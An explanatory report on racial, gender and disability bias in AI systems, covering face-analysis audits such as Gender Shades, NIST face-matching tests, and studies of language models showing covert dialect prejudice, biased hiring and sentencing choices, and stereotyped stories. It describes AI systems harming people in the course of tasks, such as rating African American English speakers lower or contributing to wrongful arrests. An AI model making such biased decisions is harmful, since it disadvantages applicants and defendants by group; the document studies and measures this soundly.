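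Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and hadn't asked enough employees to test it before release (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). Google could have fixed both problems with existing methods. If the fault was rare, a larger group of employees testing the software on their own photos might still have missed it, but testers could also have run the software on a large collection of portraits and searched the labels for animal names.

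Google later found a similar fault during internal tests of its Nest home-security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed it before customers had the product, according to a person who worked there at the time. This is one anonymous account, and the 2015 scandal had taught Google what to look for. Still, it suggests that ordinary testing could find this kind of fault, and it is evidence against the idea that companies repair biased products only after publicity.

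### The blocked label

Google said in 2015 that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". It stopped applying the label "gorilla" and promised longer-term work, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. WIRED loaded the app with 40,000 images, many of them of animals, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked.

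In May 2023 The New York Times tried four companies' apps on a collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects.

| App | What the search found |
| --- | --- |
| Google Photos | Cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Most animals but few primates; "gorilla" found only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
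| Microsoft OneDrive | No animals at all |
| Amazon Photos | Results for every animal, but "gorilla" brought up many kinds of primate |

Google's and Apple's apps did find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Google's block seems to have grown since 2018, because its app no longer found baboons or orangutans either. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

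Forty-four images are enough to detect a block, especially one the company confirms, but they can't show whether the underlying software would still confuse Black people with gorillas. The test also predates the Gemini-based search in Google Photos, so it isn't evidence of what the app finds today.

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and a single mistake can do a lot of harm. It is also very hard to prove that the mistake won't happen again. If the app examined a billion photos of Black people a year and wrongly labeled one in 10 million of them a gorilla, it would still make the mistake 100 times a year. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than one in 10 million, testers would need to run the app on about 30 million photos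 of Black people without a single mistake of this kind.

This is a good argument for a quick block, but a weaker one for keeping the block for eight years. Google could have tried a narrower rule, such as showing the label only if a separate program found no person in the picture. If the first program made its mistake once in 100,000 photos and the second missed a person once in 1,000, both would fail together once in 100 million, provided their errors were independent. But if both programs had learned from too few photos of Black people, they could easily fail on the same faces, so Google would have had to repair the training data as well.

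Google used a narrower rule elsewhere. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google Vision, an image-labelling service, labelled a thermometer a "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and a "tool" when testers lightened the hand. Google apologised, then showed the "gun" label only when the software's confidence score was high.

Blocking a word does not stop the same confusion from coming back under a different word. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a later AlgorithmWatch test of cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough for Google Vision to label it as an animal instead of a human. One picture got the label "Mammals", which Google had not blocked. A Google director called the result "unacceptable" and cited the company's principle on unfair bias. The test covered only a few cartoons, and results for photographs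 could differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that Google had fixed the underlying problem.

In 2021, the year it published its five pillars, Facebook made much the same mistake as Google had. People who had watched a video featuring Black men saw an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Facebook apologised for "an unacceptable error" and switched off the recommendation feature while it investigated. The danger had been widely known for six years, and a test for it needed little more than videos of Black people and a list of animal names, so a lack of methods is a poor explanation for the failure. Ethics staff may have lacked the power to insist on such a test, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Facebook asked for one and was refused.

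Google's block fits the view that companies protect their reputations, since it removed the insult that had embarrassed Google and left a gap that few users would notice. But someone who cared only about Black users might have made the same choice in 2015. Google's motives would be easier to judge if it had published error rates for the underlying software. Google says it has diversified its image collections. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated that Google's and Apple's software could now tell primates from people, but that the companies feared the damage to their reputations if it made a mistake. If he is right, the companies have repaired the fault and keep the block as a precaution, but outsiders can't check this.

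### Gender Shades

Tests of face-analysis software give better evidence about whether such failures can be repaired, because researchers measured some of the same products before and after the companies changed them. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, told Congress that she took up the subject after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and her co-author Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft, tested products that classify a person in a photo as male or female.

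*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began by examining the collections of faces that researchers were using to test such software. The US government had designed one of them to be geographically diverse, but nearly 80% of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats, some with mostly darker-skinned populations and others with mostly lighter-skinned ones. Three people labelled the skin type of each face on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The first three types counted as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men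 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells software called Face++. In April and May 2017 they had these error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
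| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women with some of the darker skin types, close to the 50% that random guessing would give.

A company that tested its software on the government's collection could easily have missed this. With the same error rate for each group but that collection's mix of people, Microsoft's overall rate would have been about a third as high:

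(0.044 × 20.8%) + (0.160 × 6.0%) + (0.202 × 1.7%) + (0.594 × 0%) = 2.2%

The photos could have caused part of the gap, because the European ones tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photos were consistently good. In this group, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misread 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as about 11%. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

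The test couldn't show why the products failed. Face++ was almost always right about darker-skinned men but often wrong about darker-skinned women, which suggests it tended to label darker faces male. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour might not be the whole cause, and that the training photos might have included too few of the face shapes or styles of appearance common among the misclassified women. The companies hadn't said which photos they used.

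### What the named companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the results. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't named, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

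| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The fault was clearly repairable, at least on this test. Microsoft removed more than nine-tenths of its errors on darker-skinned women in about six months, so the methods can't have been far out of reach. The three named companies' overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Disagreement about fairness was no obstacle, because nobody had to accept worse service for darker-skinned women to get better service. Microsoft and IBM both stressed the importance of training data, and they mentioned the original study when they announced their improvements.

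It is less certain that the companies improved because the study named them. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. But the named companies had a strong reason to hurry, because the study let customers compare them with one another.

The founder of Kairos responded publicly to the first study and said the subject mattered to him personally as a minority founder in the industry. Months later, his company's software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, which suggests that sincere concern is not enough to fix the problem. Kairos is a small company and may have lacked the data or staff to do better, but that excuse is much less persuasive for Amazon.

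### Amazon's objections

In Amazon's response, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, AWS, called the study "misleading". Amazon was selling the software, Rekognition, to police forces.

Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for example as male or smiling, while facial recognition, which police use, tries to match it to a particular person. Wood said the two had completely different technology and training data. About two dozen AI researchers, including Gebru, disputed this in a letter covered in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. They wrote that many specialists regard the two tasks as closely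 related and that developers can use the same face datasets to train software for both, so bias in one was a reason to worry about the other.

Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing sex isn't an error rate for identifying suspects, but it is still a warning, as stated in the letter. Neither argument could replace a direct test of how accurately Rekognition matches faces of people with different skin types.

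Wood also complained that the researchers hadn't disclosed a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon recommended that police ignore any match below 99%. A threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0% for darker-skinned women with IBM's system, while IBM reported 3.5% on its own version of the test because it counted only answers above 99% confidence.

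But a threshold can hide a gap between groups as well as reduce it. Suppose software judges 100 darker-skinned women and gets 17 wrong. A strict threshold discards 40 of the answers, including 15 of the mistakes. Two of the remaining 60 are wrong, an error rate of about 3%, but the software has no answer for 40 of the women. If it discards only two answers in 100 for lighter-skinned men, it still serves the two groups very differently. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of faces left without an answer.

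The threshold mattered only if customers used it. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quoted a sheriff's office in Washington County: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini added that software can report high confidence and still be wrong.

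Finally, Wood said the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved that November. Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that customers might still be using older versions, and that Amazon had told the public too little about its photos for anyone to assess the result. Skin colour varies a lot within an ethnic group, so a set of African American faces could contain few of the darkest ones.

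### How far the repairs went

A later test by some of the same researchers supports Amazon's claim to have improved. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. By October 2019 the gap between the best and worst groups in guessing sex was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. The test didn't use the parliamentary photos from Gender Shades, so Microsoft and Amazon hadn't simply tuned their software to those faces.

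The same products did much worse at guessing age. An answer counted as correct if it was within eight years. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's product was 29.5 percentage points less accurate than for lighter-skinned women, and Amazon's was 29.1 points less accurate than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers suggested that public audits may encourage companies to close gaps only on the tasks auditors have tested.

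If so, the critics who see ethics washing predicted the pattern well, because the companies repaired roughly the failures that had been publicized. But guessing age is harder, and the companies' products got it wrong much more often for everyone. With only 20 celebrities in each group, a few people who looked unusually young could also have affected the result. The researchers worked out ages from the dates the photos went online, and some photos may have been taken earlier. Nobody had measured the age gap before, so it may already have been shrinking. The finding is better evidence that a repair on one task doesn't carry over to another than it is of anyone's motives.

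Some repairs also raised ethical problems that error rates don't measure. IBM's collaboration with Buolamwini informed a new database of a million face images, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to be in a face-recognition database. In 2019, contractors collecting face scans for Google, which wanted more scans of people with dark skin, reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing". Collecting more varied data can make a product fairer for its users while exploiting the people who supply the data, so a company that promises both fairness and privacy has to get proper consent.

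### Matching faces

The direct evidence on face recognition comes from a 2019 study of 189 algorithms by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST reported that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and that the size of the difference depended on the algorithm. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. If a stranger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as a white person, the chance of passing as an Asian or African American person would be 1 in 100 with a hundredfold difference.

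These results came nearly two years after Gender Shades, so the quick repairs to software that guessed people's sex had not fixed face matching across the industry. But the large variation between algorithms is encouraging, because it means some developers had already found ways to keep the gap small.

NIST has continued to test new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarises how often each algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person or matches photos of different people, and how these error rates vary by age, sex and race. A buyer can use the results to compare products, but they don't reduce to one figure for the whole industry.

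In more recent slides, NIST reports "broad durable gains" in accuracy for one American developer between 2017 and 2026, and warns of the risk when customers keep using old algorithms. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and demographic gaps in age estimation were also falling among the newest algorithms.

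Better software doesn't help someone police misidentified using an old product, or someone whose match they never checked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026 that involved mistaken matches. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. Police could have prevented that mistake without better software, because surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

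### Products that companies withdrew

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, all three American companies restricted their face recognition products. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a federal law governing it.

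Accuracy alone can't explain the timing. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap that Gender Shades found two years earlier, and Amazon had greatly reduced its own by October 2019. Civil rights groups, shareholders and some of Amazon's employees had urged the company to stop selling to the police well before the protests, and it had refused. Companies' concern for their reputations explains the sudden change better than any new discovery about the software. But the companies gave up sales rather than just changing their wording, and the decision dealt with a problem that better accuracy couldn't solve. As Buolamwini had told Congress the year before, governments can abuse face recognition however accurate it is.

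Microsoft went further in 2022, when it stopped offering software to read emotions from faces and began to retire the features that guessed a person's sex and age. Its most successful repair had been to the guessing of sex, and by then its software made few mistakes when judged against the labels "male" and "female". But those labels leave out some transgender and non-binary people, and even a correct guess can help a customer stereotype or discriminate. Microsoft cited such misuse as a reason for retiring the features.

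## Does training against bias change what language models do or only what they say?

Repairs to language models are harder to measure than repairs to face-analysis software, where researchers could check every answer against a photo's label. A model can describe Black Americans very favourably and still give lower ratings to people who write in a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Companies train their models not to express prejudice, and the training works well on direct questions about race or sex. It has also changed some decisions. In one large hiring experiment, every model released since 2024 treated applicants with Black-sounding names at least as well as identical applicants with white-sounding ones. But training has done much less to reduce bias in judgements where only a person's way of writing hints at their race.

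### Where a company can act

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so a company can start reducing bias by choosing that text. It can filter out slurs and openly racist pages, but it can't easily filter out a pattern spread across millions of harmless sentences. For example, if most nurses in the text are women, the model learns to expect a nurse to be a woman.

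Next, the company has people compare the model's answers and trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers call this step, together with related training on chosen examples, alignment. It can correct problems that a rater can see in an answer, such as an insult or a sweeping claim about a religion. But a rater who reads that an applicant is "not recommended" can't tell whether the model would have recommended the same person under a different name. To train against that kind of bias, a company has to compare the model's answers to pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and reward equal treatment.

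The company can also put instructions in the system prompt, which is easy and takes effect at once. The instructions can tell a model to ignore race and sex, but this helps little if other words carry the same information, as Amazon's engineers found with their recruiting tool. Instructions can also stop working when the setting changes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that anti-bias instructions cut the measured bias in its hiring tests to almost nothing. But when the researchers kept the same instructions and added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates for different groups differed by up to 15% in some combinations of model, company and wording.

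The last place a company can act is the output filter, a separate program that suppresses bad answers by blocking or replacing them. Filters work well against slurs, which are offensive wherever they appear. But a filter that reads one answer at a time, like a human rater, can't tell whether a one-word rejection of a job applicant is biased.

### The same message in two dialects

The first strong evidence that alignment had missed some bias came from an experiment that varied dialect and never mentioned race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a phrase such as "a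 person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They got similar results with tweets in the two dialects that didn't share a meaning.

The researchers tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, four of T5, two of RoBERTa, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, their strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". Across the models, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that Americans had reported in a series of studies going back to 1933.

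The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They linked speakers of African American English more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and less with professor, psychologist and economist. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and text with random errors showed that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

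Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on human preferences, with GPT-3.5, which had, to see what that training had changed. They scored the models' stereotypes from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open, about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Hidden, about speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the open and hidden stereotypes grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1 because the open stereotypes improved, while the hidden ones improved only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. However, each score averaged only nine prompts, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways. Larger models were also better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers.

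According to Hofmann and colleagues, most people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters mark it down. Fewer people recognise prejudice against a dialect, and common sets of preference data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If they are right, the training failed because it wasn't designed to address this kind of bias.

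The job results are more worrying than the trial results, because employers already use software to assess applicants' writing. Courts don't convict people based on a tweet, so the trial percentages don't predict real verdicts.

### Newer models and side-by-side comparisons

All 12 of those models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs of tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. All three tended to rate the standard version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gap was moderate for "articulate" (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations) and negligible for "determined".

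The gaps generally widened when a model saw both versions at once. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by 52% on average. Employers often want to rank applicants against one another, so a company that tested its model on one application at a time could underestimate the bias in that ranking.

Naming the dialects made the side-by-side gaps even wider for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. This complicates the idea that training has removed open prejudice and left only the hidden kind. One possible reason is that naming a dialect doesn't trigger the caution about race that models learn in training.

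Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give each tweet in the dialect the same scores it had given the standard version. This reduced the average gap for about half the traits but widened it for others, and it was less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Asking the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording. Developers can find this bias with published methods but don't yet have a dependable way to remove it.

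The study shows that the fault persisted through at least one more generation of alignment. The three models date from 2024 and are well behind today's strongest, so the study isn't evidence that the newest models have it.

### Models that pass direct questions

Psychologists have long known that people who sincerely reject a stereotype may still link the words in it. Bai and colleagues adapted a test of such links for language models. A model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to put a name such as Ben or Julia next to each. The score adds the share of career words with a man's name to the share of family words with a woman's name, then subtracts one. If a model gives men's names to five of seven career words and women's names to six of seven family words, it scores:

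5/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.57

Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, in language models that showed little bias when asked directly. They scored the models' choices on a scale where 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test 50 times for each of those 15 stereotypes to see whether models showed less bias when they reasoned, meaning they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The average scores, converted to percentages, give the share of choices that fitted the stereotype, where 50% would mean no preference.

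| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 73% |

Reasoning removed most of the measured bias in Claude and the OpenAI models but had no significant effect on the other two. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because the comparison used two different models. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near negative words like "damage". Reasoning didn't produce a similar reduction there, so it doesn't seem to weaken every learned association. More likely, it lets some models detect a social stereotype and apply their alignment training. Many companies now turn reasoning on by default, so testing a model without it may overstate the bias users encounter.

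The word test can be criticized because a model has to choose a name for every word, and someone who knows a stereotype exists could reproduce it without believing it or acting on it. But Apsel and Jones note that Bai and colleagues also found bias when models chose people for jobs and other roles.

### Hiring tests that point the other way

The best evidence that alignment changes decisions comes from hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one typically Black and the other typically white. The model answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

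GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Its gap was therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This was larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to real employers. But of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

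The result is encouraging, but only one of the models dates from 2023, so the apparent reversal has only that model as its starting point. The names also came from well-known experiments, the first published in 2004, and developers may have trained their models against this kind of test.

The model that favoured Black names most was Llama-3.1-8B, which Kondapally and colleagues had found to rate African American English less favourably. The two studies gave it different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a model can favour a Black applicant's name and mark down the same person for writing in African American English. A direct test would put the name and the dialect in one application.

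Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the cause. They tested 29 models across 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's group. For ten models, they compared the version before alignment with the finished one. The table shows how much more or less often candidates from each group succeeded than equally qualified candidates outside it. The figures for models are calculated from the paper's estimates for those ten pairs, and the figures for human employers come from earlier field experiments.

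| Group | Human employers | Models before alignment | Models after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates | −32% | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled candidates | −41% | −3% | −8% |

Alignment changed what these models did. It increased the advantage for women and Black candidates about fivefold and made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. These multiples are large partly because the models had barely responded to anything before alignment, including qualifications. Alignment also multiplied the weight of qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, so the penalty for disability grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to that weight.

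Wang and colleagues suspect that the disability penalty comes from the alignment data. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, passages supporting equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those supporting gender equality and 40% rarer than those supporting racial equality. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank.

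People will disagree about whether these preferences are a fault. Someone who wants to make up for discrimination by human employers might welcome the advantage for Black candidates, while Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as unequal treatment. Hardly anyone would defend the penalty for equally qualified disabled candidates, which a company would have missed if it had tested only for bias against women and Black people.

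### What companies report and what StereoTales found

Companies publish some bias results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test, according to Anthropic's system card. Many BBQ questions describe two people from different groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that nobody can know, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The score is real progress, but it leaves almost no room to tell a good model from a better one. The test also measures whether a model avoids a stereotype when the question makes that stereotype easy to recognize.

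In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to write stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The models invented everything else and produced about 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the main character's age, job, education and other characteristics from each story.

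The researchers looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected. Suppose 5% of main characters worked in finance, but 15% of the Jewish ones did. The ratio would be three, and the pair would count as an association if it was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found 1,580 associations and asked 247 people in the UK whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype. They called an association harmful only if the typical rater said it reinforced one.

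Each model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations and about 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so a company that tests only in English will miss many of them.

Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and benefits when standard tests look inadequate. Giskard has published the data and code, so others can check the results. The French technology site LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the study with the complaints about Gemini in August, but a pattern across thousands of stories is a different fault from a single alarming answer. The count of associations doesn't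 show how often a user would encounter one. Most of the raters were white, and all lived in one country, so they may have overlooked stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

The study helps explain why the stages of mitigation miss such patterns. A single story about a Jewish banker is unobjectionable, so there is no reason for a rater or filter to reject it. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse characters didn't.

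Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to judge the associations. Compared with the human raters, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overestimated the harm of gender stereotypes. If a company uses a language model as a filter, the filter may therefore be weakest on subjects neglected in alignment.

### Accents

Models that accept speech can respond to a voice as well as to the words. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), models gave advice to speakers with different accents, and another model compared the answers. In 88% of comparisons, the answers were equally respectful. But answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest share for any accent, and the difference was in helpfulness. A rater would notice a polite tone first, so this is close to the pattern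 that Hofmann and colleagues found in text. However, when the same answers were ranked another way, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

Other results are more reassuring. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models relatively robust to demographic differences between speakers, and much more sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the possible answers. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how much models' answers varied with accent in several tasks. In its second set of recordings, the average disparity score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, so a good result in one task is a poor guide to results in another.

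A language model that scores text without racial bias can also produce biased results if the transcripts it receives are less accurate for some racial groups. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe interview answers and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment, so the racial gap in speech recognition can carry over into hiring. If the transcript gets one word in five wrong, the model can mark the answer down as unclear even if it has no information about the speaker's race.

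### Do laboratory tests predict harm?

Small changes to a test can alter its result. Vohra and Ravikiran published their plan before testing models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Without that correction, 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 84% of the time, even if no real differences existed. Asking the models for a ranking instead of a rating changed their answers about as much as the names did.

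The same paper describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different ways of signalling the same group had effects that only partly overlapped and were sometimes opposite. This may be why researchers at the University of Washington found that three models ranking CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time, while Gao and colleagues later found almost the reverse with yes-or-no questions. The two studies also used different models.

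The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also change a model's bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), advertisements with inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while those that stressed cultural fit led models to penalise them. No developer can test every advertisement, so some testing has to happen where an employer uses the model.

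A human reviewer may not correct the model's mistakes. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. They showed little bias on their own, but when the AI's recommendations were biased, their choices were biased in the same way.

The largest study of real decisions concerns software that isn't a language model. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics had screened all of them by scoring how applicants played online games. It tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its own researchers had reported no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. A gap meets that threshold when one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful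 group's and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio is 90%, which passes. But about 11% of the individual positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that opposite patterns in different jobs can cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

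| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 70 | 60 | No shortfall |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 92% |

The combined figure passes, although the software recommends Black applicants for finance only two-thirds as often as white ones.

The data has gaps, since about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Employers also used the recommendations in different ways, so a bad score didn't always mean a rejection. And a low ratio prompts an investigation but doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination. But this evidence comes from real applications, and it shows that a company can work on bias, pass its own test and still disadvantage a group in particular jobs. A language model that passes on average across occupations could easily do the same.

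### Testing decisions as well as answers

Laboratory results therefore can't show how many people a language model has unfairly turned down, and an untested decision isn't necessarily biased. GPT-5.4-mini did well on names, and many of the biases that researchers found were small or ran in an unexpected direction. That is a good reason to test the decisions themselves, because a model's statements about a group don't predict how it will treat the group's members. GPT-4 praised African Americans but marked down their dialect, and aligned models gave women an advantage despite answering questions about sex even-handedly.

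Such tests are affordable. If a model made split decisions as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, a company would need about 1,000 pairs of applications for a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Pairs that differ by dialect are harder to write than pairs that differ by name, but Hofmann and colleagues used an existing set. A lack of methods was a fair excuse for missing dialect bias before 2024, but it is now a weaker excuse for not testing for the bias than for not removing it.

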